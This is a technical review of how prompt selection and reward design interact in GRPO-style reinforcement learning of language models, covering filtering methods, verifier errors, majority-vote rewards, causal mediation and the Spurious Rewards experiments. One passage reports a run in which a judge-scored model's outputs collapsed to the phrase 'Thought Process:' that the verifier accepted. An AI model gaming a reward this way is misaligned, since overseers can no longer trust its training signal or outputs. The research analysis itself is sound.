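The limit raises ReNCE's score by four points and makes no clear difference to DAPO's average. When every mixed group was allowed in, ReNCE improved at first and then got worse. Zhang and Stratos suspect that groups with few wrong answers give their method too little to contrast. Although DAPO's average held steady, the limit lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 49.2 to 44.2 and raised its score on AIME 2025 from 35.8 to 43.3. With 120 attempts on each test, that is six fewer right answers on AIME 2024 and nine more on AIME 2025.

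*Logics-STEM*, another training recipe, keeps prompts with mean scores from 0.1 to 0.95. With right-or-wrong rewards, the effect of these limits depends on the group size, G. At G = 8, groups with both right and wrong answers (mixed groups) have means from 0.125 to 0.875, so the limits exclude only zero-variance groups. At G = 16, a group with one right answer has a mean of 0.0625 and is dropped, while a group with one wrong answer has a mean of 0.9375 and is kept. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 would then lose two thirds of its mixed groups. The same limits can therefore have no effect on mixed groups in one run and cut the weight of hard prompts by more than half in another.

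### Filters that run before training

An offline filter, like the one in *SAGE*, has the model, or another model, attempt every problem before training starts, then deletes problems whose pass rates fall outside chosen limits. This takes little compute, but the measurements go out of date. If a model attempts each of the pool's 200 hard prompts eight times, about 133 of them will get no right answers, and the filter will delete them permanently. In the earlier example of an improving model, hard prompts later supplied 84% of the mixed groups.

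Zhao and colleagues compared their method with POLARIS, a recipe that repeats the filtering in stages. At each stage, the current model attempts the training set again, and the program drops prompts that have become trivial or that the model still can't solve. A dropped prompt could in principle return at the next stage if the program tests it again. Between stages, the selection isn't updated as the model changes.

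### Predicting the outcome before sampling

Dynamic sampling spends compute generating answers and then discards many of them. Several methods try to predict which prompts will be useless and skip them before the model generates any answers. These methods base their predictions on different information, so they don't all overlook the same prompts.

**GRESO**, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, uses only the prompt's own record. If the last z groups for a prompt were all zero-variance, the program skips it with probability

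1 − e^z

where e is an exploration rate between 0 and 1. With e = 0.5, a prompt with one zero-variance group behind it gets a turn half the time it comes up, and a prompt with five in a row gets one turn in 32. A single mixed group resets z to zero. The program raises or lowers e by one percentage point per step to hold the share of zero-variance groups near a target, and it keeps separate rates for prompts that are too easy and too hard. After sampling, it still discards zero-variance groups and refills the batch.

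GRESO relies on zero-variance prompts staying that way. Zheng and colleagues report that over 90% of the zero-variance prompts in a given pass had also been zero-variance in some earlier pass, and that about 20% of formerly zero-variance prompts became useful again. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because if 80% of prompts give zero-variance groups late in training, most prompts will have done so at least once, even if a prompt's past results don't predict its future ones. The filter's results are more convincing. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, more than 70% of the prompts GRESO chose late in training gave mixed groups, compared with about 20% for dynamic sampling.

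GRESO gives less weight to prompts that only sometimes produce mixed groups. At G = 8, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 13% chance of producing five zero-variance groups in a row. With e fixed at 0.5, GRESO would then take 32 passes on average to sample it again, whereas dynamic sampling would try it on every pass. Most runs end in fewer than 32 passes.

**DEPO**, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a small BERT-type language model to predict each problem's current pass rate from its text, and keeps prompts with predictions between 0.2 and 0.8. Filtering starts after the first 100 steps, during which the predictor learns from the results of ordinary GRPO training. The predictor continues learning afterwards. Because it generalises from the text, its prediction for a skipped prompt can change even though the policy model never attempts that prompt.

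The range excludes many useful prompts. At G = 8, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.19 gives a mixed group 81% of the time, but even a perfect predictor would reject it because it falls outside the range. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected prompts would not have produced zero-variance groups and that prediction errors can remove informative prompts. As they made the filter more selective, accuracy rose until the filter was discarding about 41% of candidates, then fell.

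They also report that the average training reward jumped when filtering began, and they treat this as evidence for the method. A filter that removes mostly unsolvable problems would raise the average even if the model had learned nothing new. *DAPO* found that the final reward on training problems often correlated little with accuracy on other problems.

**GPS**, the method in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains a small network on the run's whole history, so that results on one problem inform the predicted pass rates of similar ones. It scores a prompt with predicted pass rate γ as −(γ − 0.5)², which is highest at γ = 0.5. This score alone would fill every batch with the prompts whose predicted pass rates are closest to 0.5, so GPS adds a bonus for prompts that differ from each other and from the previous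 batch. It builds each batch greedily, one prompt at a time.

When Qu and colleagues removed that bonus, performance dropped substantially on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The extra variety may also help the predictor, which would otherwise get results only for prompts whose pass rates it already predicts to be near 0.5.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses a smaller model's results to choose training problems for a larger one. Before training a 7-billion-parameter model, it has a 3-billion-parameter model attempt each of 250 maths problems 16 times. It keeps counts of successes and failures for each problem, starting from the smaller model's results scaled down to the weight of about four attempts. From these counts it calculates the chance of a mixed group, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the pass rate. At each step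 it trains the larger model on the eight problems with the highest chance and adds the new results to their counts.

Starting scores from another model can be badly wrong. Sha and colleagues identified 76 problems on which the 7-billion-parameter model had more than an 80% chance of a mixed group. The smaller model had solved 21 of these every time or never. Their formula gives such a problem a starting expected chance of about 0.001, compared with 0.89 for one that the smaller model solved half the time. The program gets new results only for the problems it selects, so it can't correct a misjudged problem's low score until the scores of other problems fall below it and the problem is selected.

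In the run that Sha and colleagues recorded, the model had attempted 69 of the 76 problems by step 30, so it had attempted at least 14 of the 21 misjudged ones. But the pool held only 250 problems, and with eight places per step, the top of the ranking changes quickly. In a dataset of DAPO's size, training could end before a misjudged problem is attempted.

Sha and colleagues rank prompts by their chance of producing a mixed group, and they justify this with a small theorem. If the standard deviation used to normalize the advantages divides by G − 1, the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to G − 1, whether one answer is right or half of them are. All mixed groups are therefore equal by this measure, although their weights on the contrast D still differ.

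### Which prompts can come back

| Method | What goes in | What the model trains on | What can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | New answers to each prompt | Every mixed group | Every prompt |
| ReNCE | New answers to each prompt | Mixed groups with at most half the answers right | Any prompt that has never passed the 80% mark |
| One-off offline filter | Answers from before training | Prompts inside the limits | Nothing that the filter deleted |
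| GRESO | The prompt's run of zero-variance groups | Mixed groups from the prompts it samples | Every prompt, after longer and longer waits |
| DEPO | The problem text and earlier results | Prompts with predicted pass rates of 0.2 to 0.8 | A prompt whose prediction moves back into range |
| GPS | Results from all prompts so far | A varied batch with predictions near 0.5 | A prompt whose predicted pass rate or variety bonus improves |
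| ThinkPrior | A smaller model's pass rates and results so far | Prompts with the highest expected chance of a mixed group | A prompt that outlasts those ranked above it |

Pruning doesn't have to change the objective. *DPPO* prunes prompts and rescales the updates from the rest so that training keeps its original objective. The principle is an old one from survey sampling. If the program keeps prompt q with probability s_q and its usual average update is g_q, it multiplies the update by 1/s_q whenever it keeps the prompt. The average is then

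s_q × (1/s_q) × g_q = g_q

A prompt used on one turn in four gets four times the weight on that turn. These rare, heavily weighted updates make the gradient noisier.

The correction works only if s_q is above zero. A prompt with no chance of selection never produces an update to reweight, and 1/s_q is undefined. Scaling up the other prompts' updates can restore the overall size of the gradient, but it can't recover the direction in which the missing prompt would have moved the model.

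GRESO could use this correction because its probability of sampling each prompt is known, but the published algorithm doesn't. The factor would be 1/e^z, or 32 for the prompt with five zero-variance groups in a row at e = 0.5. DEPO's fixed range, ThinkPrior's top eight and ReNCE's list of mastered prompts all give some prompts a probability of zero, for one step or for the rest of the run. These methods could use the correction only if they gave every prompt at least a small chance of being sampled at each step.

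### Where the results disagree

Most comparisons favour filtering. Qu and colleagues trained two models on 40,300 competition problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks:

| Selection | 1.5B model, average | Hours | 7B model, average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| GRESO | 55.2 | 27 | 65.8 | 53 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

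Dynamic sampling gains about 1.5 points over uniform sampling but takes nearly twice as long. Sha and colleagues found a larger gain. In three runs of 60 steps each, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 60.5% with DAPO's filtering and 54.5% without, but the filtered runs generated about 138 answers per step instead of 64. In both comparisons, the unfiltered runs generated fewer answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the filter rather than the extra answers.

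In *Cost-Aware Learning*, plain GRPO averaged 71.2 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.6 for the version that discards zero-variance groups. The gap is too small to show that this filtering does harm, but the result counts against the idea that it reliably improves the final model.

Zhang and Stratos gave GRPO more rounds of sampling than the other methods (200, compared with 80 for DAPO). DAPO still scored higher on average (61.8 to 60.3), helped by its other changes to GRPO. GRPO scored much higher on AIME 2025 (48.3 to 35.8).

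GRESO's results also vary. In Zheng and colleagues' own six comparisons, it scored within 0.6 points of dynamic sampling and generated a third to 70% fewer answers. A 1,000-step run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 88 hours instead of 178. In Qu and colleagues' tests, GRESO scored more than a point below dynamic sampling on both models and saved only three hours on the smaller one. One likely reason is that GRESO relies on the model's earlier attempts at a prompt, so it can do little on a first pass through a large dataset. This fits Sha and colleagues' finding that 41% of GRESO's groups were zero-variance over the first ten steps, compared with 38% under uniform sampling.

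DEPO's gains over GRPO depended on the training data. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it improved on GRPO by 0.3 points on DAPO's dataset, where most problems already suited the model, by 0.8 on an easier dataset and by 1.5 on a harder one. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO scored 39.4, GRPO 37.9 and the full DAPO recipe 39.8. When Zhao and colleagues replaced DAPO's dynamic sampling with DEPO's filter and kept DAPO's other changes, the score rose to 40.3 and training took 530 GPU hours instead of 905. This suggests that training can skip many mixed groups without lowering accuracy on maths tests, though the margin over DAPO is only half a point.

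Differences of this size need many repeated runs to confirm. With three runs each, Sha and colleagues first found that ThinkPrior beat an otherwise similar version without the smaller model's pass rates by 3.3 points on MATH-500. With sixteen runs each, the difference shrank to 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 3.5). ThinkPrior still wasted fewer answers, and adding it to dynamic sampling reduced the number of answers needed for the same average accuracy by 10.6%. This saved about 875 answers per run, but the smaller model had written 4,000 to produce the starting scores.

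## Why does changing the reward change the prompts too?

The 289 mixed groups in the pool of 1,000 prompts depend on the verifier as much as on the model. A different reward produces ties on different prompts, so two runs that differ only in their reward learn from different prompts from the first step, when their models are still identical.

### One pool, six rewards

For a reward with two possible values, let q be the *acceptance rate*, the chance that an answer to a given prompt gets the higher value. The formula for mixed groups keeps its form, with q in place of the pass rate p:

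P(mixed) = 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

With an exact verifier, q equals p. A verifier that makes mistakes has a *false-positive rate* ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and a *false-negative rate* ρ⁻, the share of right answers it rejects. If the mistakes fall at random on the wrong and the right answers,

q = ρ⁺ + J × p, with J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses this model. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, J = 0.9. A prompt the language model never solves then has an acceptance rate of 10% and gives a mixed group 57% of the time.

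The table shows the expected number of mixed groups from one pass through the pool at G = 8. The second and fourth rows use error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, one for a rule-based checker and one for a language model used as the verifier.

| Reward | 300 prompts at p = 0 | 200 at 0.05 | 200 at 0.5 | 300 at 0.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 0 | 67 | 198 | 23 | 289 |
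| Rejects 10.4% of right answers | 0 | 61 | 198 | 185 | 444 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 171 | 143 | 198 | 21 | 533 |
| Accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of right ones | 289 | 194 | 197 | 230 | 910 |
| Coin flip | 298 | 198 | 198 | 298 | 992 |
| Reward model with decimal scores | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | about 1,000 |

False negatives bring back problems the model has already mastered, because wrongly rejecting one of eight correct answers is enough to make a mixed group. False positives bring in problems the model can't solve at all. The 200 prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 hardly change from row to row.

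*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a "natural curriculum" because its updates are largest on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. This is true when the reward comes from an exact verifier. If the reward were a coin flip, every prompt would have the same chance of producing a mixed group, whatever its difficulty. A reward for putting the final answer in a box would favour prompts on which the model sometimes omits the box, and once the model always included it, every group would have zero reward variance.

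The rows for imperfect verifiers assume that mistakes are independent. But Gupta and Joshi report that checkers' failures cluster within groups, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers, although the shared prompt's difficulty may explain part of this. Clustering would lower the counts. In the extreme case, an error inverts every reward in a group, so a group of eight zeros becomes eight ones and still contributes nothing.

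A study of code generation compared inverting every reward in a group with inverting individual rewards. Inverting all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the error-free run, while inverting 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Part of the reason may be that only individual errors turn groups with identical rewards into groups with mixed rewards.

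Correcting for known error rates doesn't undo this selection. For example, Cai and colleagues' backward correction converts the verifier's mark into a reward that is right on average. If the error rates are the same for every answer, answers with the same mark still get the same reward, so the correction doesn't change which groups have mixed rewards.

### Rewards with more than two values

A *dense* reward grades answers on a scale instead of only accepting or rejecting them, so exact ties become rare. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a model that learns to rewrite search queries. With a right-or-wrong reward and G = 8, all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. A dense reward can still rank eight failed rewrites, for instance when only one recovers the key name in the question.

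Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones. This matters for HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which combines a verifier with a reward model. The verifier sorts the answers into right and wrong. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores to lie between −α and α for the wrong answers and between 1 − β and 1 + β for the right ones. Small values of α and β are meant to keep the reward model's scores from outweighing the verifier's judgment.

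In a mixed group, the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, but in a group of eight wrong answers, only the reward model's scores differ. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if those scores are evenly spaced, the best-scored wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.53 whether α is 0.05 or 1. On prompts where the verifier provides no signal, the reward model alone would therefore determine the direction of the update, and a small α would not weaken it. The same division would cancel HERO's separate weights for difficult prompts, which range from 0.5 to 2, because each weight multiplies every reward in its group.

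*SCOPE-RL* rewrites the prompts themselves. When fewer than half of the eight answers to a problem are right, its first stage replaces the prompt with a version that asks a chain of sub-questions before the main one. Answers then earn partial credit for the sub-questions they get right before their first mistake, so eight answers that all get the main question wrong can now receive different rewards. With four sub-questions, an answer earns 0.25 if the first two are right, 0.5 if all four are right, and 1 if the final result is right as well.

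Qwen3-8B-Instruct trained this way on DAPO's problems averaged 65.9% on four maths and science tests, compared with 55.8% for plain GRPO. A version that kept the method's dynamic sampler but dropped the sub-questions reached 56.9%, so the sampler alone explains little of the gain. The other nine points could come from the partial credit, the reworded prompts or the hard problems that began to contribute to training.

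### Voting on the answer

Some methods train on problems with no stored answer. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer each problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. Matching answers get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 7 and the model's eight attempts give 12 four times, 15 twice, 9 once and 20 once. An exact verifier marks all eight wrong, so the group has zero variance and contributes nothing. Under a majority vote, 12 wins and each of the four 12s gets a reward of 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each 12 and −1 for each of the other four answers. A standard deviation of 0.5 is the highest possible with rewards of 0 and 1, so a group that contributes nothing under the verifier gets the most weight GRPO can give under the vote.

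The update makes 12 more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can then gain a larger share of the vote in each round. Once all eight attempts give 12, the group's rewards have zero variance under the vote too, and the model gets no further signal from the problem.

Agreement decides which groups are mixed here, and correctness plays no part. If the same G answers cast the votes and receive the rewards, a group has zero variance only when all of them agree. With π_a as the share of the model's answers that give result a,

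P(mixed) = 1 − Σ π_a^G

The pass rates in the pool of 1,000 aren't enough to calculate this, because they don't show how often the wrong answers to a prompt repeat. If every wrong answer to a prompt is different, one pass gives about 722 mixed groups. If all the wrong answers to a prompt are the same, it gives 289, the same groups that are mixed under the verifier.

In the second case, both rewards give the prompt the same weight, but their updates point in opposite directions. In a group with one right answer and seven identical wrong ones, the verifier gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The vote reverses the signs, giving the right answer −2.65 and each wrong answer +0.38. Even a perfect match in effective prompt coverage would not reduce the difference between these two rewards.

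*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, as in the example, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, then in a vote among eight answers the wrong one wins 17% of the time and ties another 23%. Including more answers in each vote reduces the second problem but not the first.

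The timing of the vote also affects which prompts contribute to training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixed each label before training by taking a majority vote over 64 answers from the original model. Eight new answers can all miss that label, which gives a zero-variance group even if they disagree among themselves. Two papers that both report a "majority-vote reward" can therefore differ in which prompts contribute.

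### Three meanings of "the model trained on this prompt"

The word "contributed" has so far covered any prompt with a mixed group. Comparing rewards requires three separate facts about a prompt:

- **It was sampled:** the model wrote answers to it.
- **It had non-zero advantages:** the answers got different rewards, so the prompt added something to that step's update.
- **It had a non-zero expected update:** if the same model answered the prompt again and again, the updates would not cancel out on average.

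The next table counts prompts in each sense for one pass through the pool. The last column applies to the first update from each batch, before clipping can have any effect.

| Reward | Sampled | Non-zero advantages | Non-zero expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 1,000 | 289 | 700 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers at random | 1,000 | 533 | 700 |
| Accepts any answer with a phrase the model uses 10% of the time | 1,000 | 533 | 1,000 |
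| Coin flip | 1,000 | 992 | 0 |
| Reward model with decimal scores | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

A prompt can belong in either of the last two columns without belonging in the other. Under the exact verifier, a hard prompt whose eight answers all fail on this pass can still have a non-zero expected update, because one answer might succeed on another pass. Under the coin flip, nearly every prompt has non-zero advantages, but the expected update is zero for all of them.

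Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that the coin flip's advantages are spread symmetrically around zero and don't depend on the answer. Any answer is therefore as likely to get +1 as −1. The individual pushes are still large. At G = 8, their formula gives an average absolute advantage of 0.93, the same as for a prompt that the model solves half the time under an exact verifier. The coin flip therefore moves the model at every step, but in no consistent direction. If the pushes were independent and of equal size, 100 of them would typically move the model as far as ten pushes in the same direction.

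The coin's bias controls how many prompts have non-zero advantages. Shao, Li and colleagues also tried a coin that gives a reward of 1 only once in 1,000 answers. This coin would produce about eight mixed groups per pass through the pool instead of 992, and a prompt's difficulty would not affect whether its group was mixed.

The two middle rows of the table show why the number of mixed groups is not very informative by itself. Both verifiers accept wrong answers at the same rate, and each produces 533 mixed groups. If the acceptances are random, the 171 groups from unsolved prompts add only noise. Among the 200 hard prompts, the number of mixed groups rises from 67 to 143, but the expected update shrinks. Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group mean removes the false-positive rate and leaves the update multiplied by J, here 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.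 At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the weight on the pass-rate gradient ∇p falls from 2.47 to 2.00.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this kind of noise mainly through J. When J is positive, noise mostly slows learning, and when J is zero or negative, more training doesn't help. The paper also finds that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J. Selection may be one reason, since false positives turn unsolvable prompts into mixed groups that contain no information.

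If the verifier accepts a particular phrase, the unsolved prompts consistently push the model towards it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as the judge in which more than 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". As such a phrase spreads, the groups become zero-variance again, this time because the verifier accepts nearly every output. The prompts that could have corrected the habit then stop contributing to training.

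Clipping may change the coin-flip result, in which the expected update is zero. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, a gain of 0.16, while a token at 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Shao, Li and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours habits the model already has, so the expected update is not zero. Chen and colleagues calculate limits on the size of this bias and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal, although clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. Experiments with random rewards, described later, are relevant to this disagreement. Clipping has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch, because no probability has changed when the update is calculated.

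The effective number of prompts doesn't account for this cancellation, because it adds up the sizes of the advantages. For a coin-flip run it would approach 1,000, the maximum for this pool. Comparing coverage between two rewards therefore needs a further check. A researcher can freeze the model, sample many groups for the same prompt and measure the average of their updates instead of the average size of those updates.

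### Splitting a difference in generalisation

Suppose a model trained with reward A solves 60% of unfamiliar problems and one trained with reward B solves 50%. Different prompts also contributed to training under each reward, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the ten-point gap comes from the rewards and how much from the prompts.

Let Y(r, s) be the score on unfamiliar problems after training with reward r under selection s. The selection is the run's effective prompt coverage, recorded step by step. Left alone, reward A produces selection s_A and reward B produces s_B, so an ordinary experiment measures only Y(A, s_A) and Y(B, s_B). Adding and subtracting a third quantity, Y(A, s_B), splits the difference between them:

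Y(A, s_A) − Y(B, s_B) = [Y(A, s_B) − Y(B, s_B)] + [Y(A, s_A) − Y(A, s_B)]

The first bracket changes the reward and keeps the selection at s_B. The second keeps reward A and changes the selection. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Selection s_A | Selection s_B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 60 | 54 |
| Reward B | 53 | 50 |

The first bracket is 54 − 50 = 4 points and the second is 60 − 54 = 6, so selection appears to explain most of the gap. But we could equally well split the gap using Y(B, s_A). With the selection held at s_A, changing the reward is worth 60 − 53 = 7 points, and changing the selection under reward B is worth 53 − 50 = 3, so the reward appears to explain most of the gap. Both calculations are correct. They differ by three points because s_A adds 6 points under reward A but only 3 under reward B, and that difference comes from the combination of reward and selection,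 not from either alone.

The standard source for this problem is *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In Pearl's terms, the *total effect* of switching from B to A is 10 points. The *natural direct effect* is the effect of switching the reward while keeping the selection as it would have been under B, which is 4. The *natural indirect effect* is the effect of keeping reward B but changing the selection to what it would have been under A, which is 3. These two add up to 7, not 10. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of switching *back* from A to B. That indirect effect, from changing the selection from s_A to s_B under reward A, is −6 points, and 4 − (−6) = 10. The direct and indirect effects of the same switch are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, where the effect of one variable doesn't depend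 on the value of another.

Training a language model is unlikely to be linear in this sense. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only when combined with aspirin. The drug has no effect if we hold aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, but it works if we hold aspirin at a normal dose. A reward that gives partial credit on unsolved problems could behave the same way. The partial credit would look useless if we kept the exact verifier's selection, which includes no unsolved problems, but it might help a lot if we included them.

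A researcher could also use a selection other than s_A or s_B, for example by giving every prompt in a fixed list equal weight under both rewards. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a *standardized* direct effect, which holds the intermediate variable at any chosen distribution, and treats the natural direct effect as one case of it. Pearl calls the effect at one fixed setting a *controlled* direct effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that a controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect, so it measures what the reward does under that selection but leaves the rest of the gap unexplained.

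Some combinations can't be run. If A is a reward model and B an exact verifier, s_A includes updates from the 300 unsolved prompts, but B scores every answer to those prompts zero, so they produce no updates under B. A comparison at equal selection then has to use groups that are mixed under both rewards, about 289 per pass in the pool, and its result applies only to prompts that can produce such groups.

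HERO's published results show how much an ordinary comparison leaves open. On maths problems with answers that are hard to verify, models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored as follows:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward model only | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 57.1 |
| HERO | 66.3 |

The two causes can't be separated in HERO's 9.2-point lead over the verifier, because HERO both adds finer grades within mixed groups and gets signal from groups that the verifier marks all right or all wrong. Its 11.7-point lead over the reward model is easier to interpret because both rewards give nearly every group non-zero advantages. Prompt selection therefore differs less between them, at least at the start, and more of the gap probably comes from which answers each reward scores higher. Wide coverage isn't enough, since the reward model gets signal from nearly every prompt but has the lowest score. When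 Tao and colleagues tested it as a verifier on a set of hard-to-verify problems, it accepted 18% to 46% of wrong answers, depending on the threshold.

### A mediator, not a confounder

In the strict sense, prompt selection usually doesn't confound comparisons of rewards. A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, or at least a difference between the groups that existed independently of the treatment. If a team tried reward A on an easy dataset and reward B on a hard one, the dataset would confound the comparison, and using the same dataset for both would fix the problem.

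Selection during training results from the choice of reward and in turn affects the final model, which makes it a *mediator*. Giving both runs the same dataset, starting model and random seed doesn't remove it. The ten-point gap in the example is still the correct effect of switching from B to A, and part of that effect passes through the prompts. Adjusting for selection as if it were a confounder would remove that part instead of making the estimate of the total effect more accurate.

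A single study can select prompts both before and during training. One of the rewards in *Spurious Rewards* accepts only a chosen *wrong* answer. To build it, Shao, Li and colleagues took the model's majority vote on every training problem and kept only the problems on which the vote was wrong. Models trained with this reward therefore started from a different set of problems than models trained with the other rewards. Because this difference existed before training, it works like an ordinary confounder. Training with the other rewards on the same subset would remove it, but would not remove the selection that happens during training.

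The distinction also affects which statistical fixes can work. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the conditions for estimating natural effects from ordinary data. No uncontrolled common cause may link the treatment to the outcome, the treatment to the mediator, or the mediator to the outcome. Assigning rewards to runs at random rules out the first two kinds of common cause but not the third, because the selection itself isn't randomized.

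The third condition fails in RLVR because the reward affects the model's ability halfway through a run, and that ability affects both which prompts give mixed groups later and the final score. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that, in most settings, natural direct and indirect effects can't be identified when the treatment affects such a common cause. Logging every mixed group and comparing runs with similar logs would therefore not be enough to isolate the effect of the reward.

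Pearl describes a further difficulty for medical researchers. To measure a natural direct effect, they would have to observe each patient without the drug, note how much aspirin the patient took, and then treat the same patient with the drug and that amount of aspirin. Few patients can be returned to their original state for a second trial, but a researcher can restart a language model from its saved starting weights. The researcher can train one copy with reward B, record the selection, and impose it on a second copy that trains with reward A. This experiment measures Y(A, s_B), as long as reward A can supply the updates. A later section sets out the design.

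### When the total difference is enough

A team that only wants to choose between two complete training recipes doesn't need to know whether a gain came through the reward or the prompts. If recipe A gives a better model than recipe B on the team's own data, with the same budget, the team should use A. Pearl similarly argues that the total effect is the right quantity for judging the drug's benefit to a population that will go on taking aspirin as before.

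*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares plain GRPO to GRPO with a dense reward, which scores each step of a solution by generating several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. These continuations make up 91% of all the tokens generated with the dense reward. For the same number of tokens, plain GRPO makes 584 updates and the dense-reward version makes 50. A team with a fixed budget should count all the continuation tokens, whereas a researcher studying the effect of a single dense-reward update should compare the methods at equal numbers of updates.

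The split is necessary when a claim is about the reward's direct effect, such as "Rewarding each reasoning step leads to more general skills than rewarding the final answer." A higher score for the step-by-step recipe doesn't establish this claim, because the dense reward could produce the same score just by making more hard problems contribute to training. In that case, plain GRPO might get the same benefit from a larger group size or a better choice of prompts.

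Separating the direct effect from the total effect is also necessary when someone wants to apply a result to different data. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots, so its total effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. The direct effect varies less between populations. For rewards, the dataset corresponds to the population. In the pool of 1,000, the six rewards in the first table give between 289 and about 1,000 mixed groups. On the 200 coin-flip prompts alone, they give between 197 and 200. If a reward's advantage in the full pool came from including the unsolved problems, a team that had already filtered its dataset to medium-difficulty problems would not get that advantage.

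## What have comparisons of rewards on the same prompts found?

In the best-known comparison of rewards on the same prompts, coin-flip rewards improved a language model almost three quarters as much as a verifier's rewards did.

### Coin flips and wrong answers

For *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on the DeepScaleR set of maths problems. They changed only the reward between runs. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. The table shows how many percentage points it gained in 300 steps with each reward.

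| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Heads in a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the incorrect-answer run used a different set of problems.

The results differed on other models. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, every reward except the random one clearly raised accuracy. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the random, incorrect and format rewards mostly changed nothing or lowered accuracy.

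Gupta and Joshi describe a related PPO experiment. When the verifier's marks were reversed on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. At 50%, where the marks no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the model learned nothing. Uninformative rewards therefore don't reliably help, even within the Qwen family.

### Existing habits and clipping

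Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained code, though the model could not run it. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training with the coin-flip reward, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points (0.306 × 32.9), or half the gain. In a direct test, the team forced the untrained model to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The code habit could therefore explain much of the 21.4-point gain, but probably not all of it. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive text as another habit that training may strengthen.

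The same opening sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and OLMo2-7B's from 9.0% to 7.8%. Strengthening this habit wouldn't help those models, which fits their lack of gains.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason a random reward can strengthen a habit. Clipping lets a token that is already likely gain more probability than an unlikely one. They removed its effect in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the mini-batches, and generating fewer answers per step. The last two leave only one update per batch, so no probability can reach the clipping limit. The model gained about 21 points with clipping, but showed no robust improvement in 650 steps without it.

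However, unclipped runs with different random seeds varied widely, and some improved a lot by chance. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a gain, and measuring how much it helps would take many runs with and without it. Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis in 2025, but as the explanation in the abstract of their 2026 revision.

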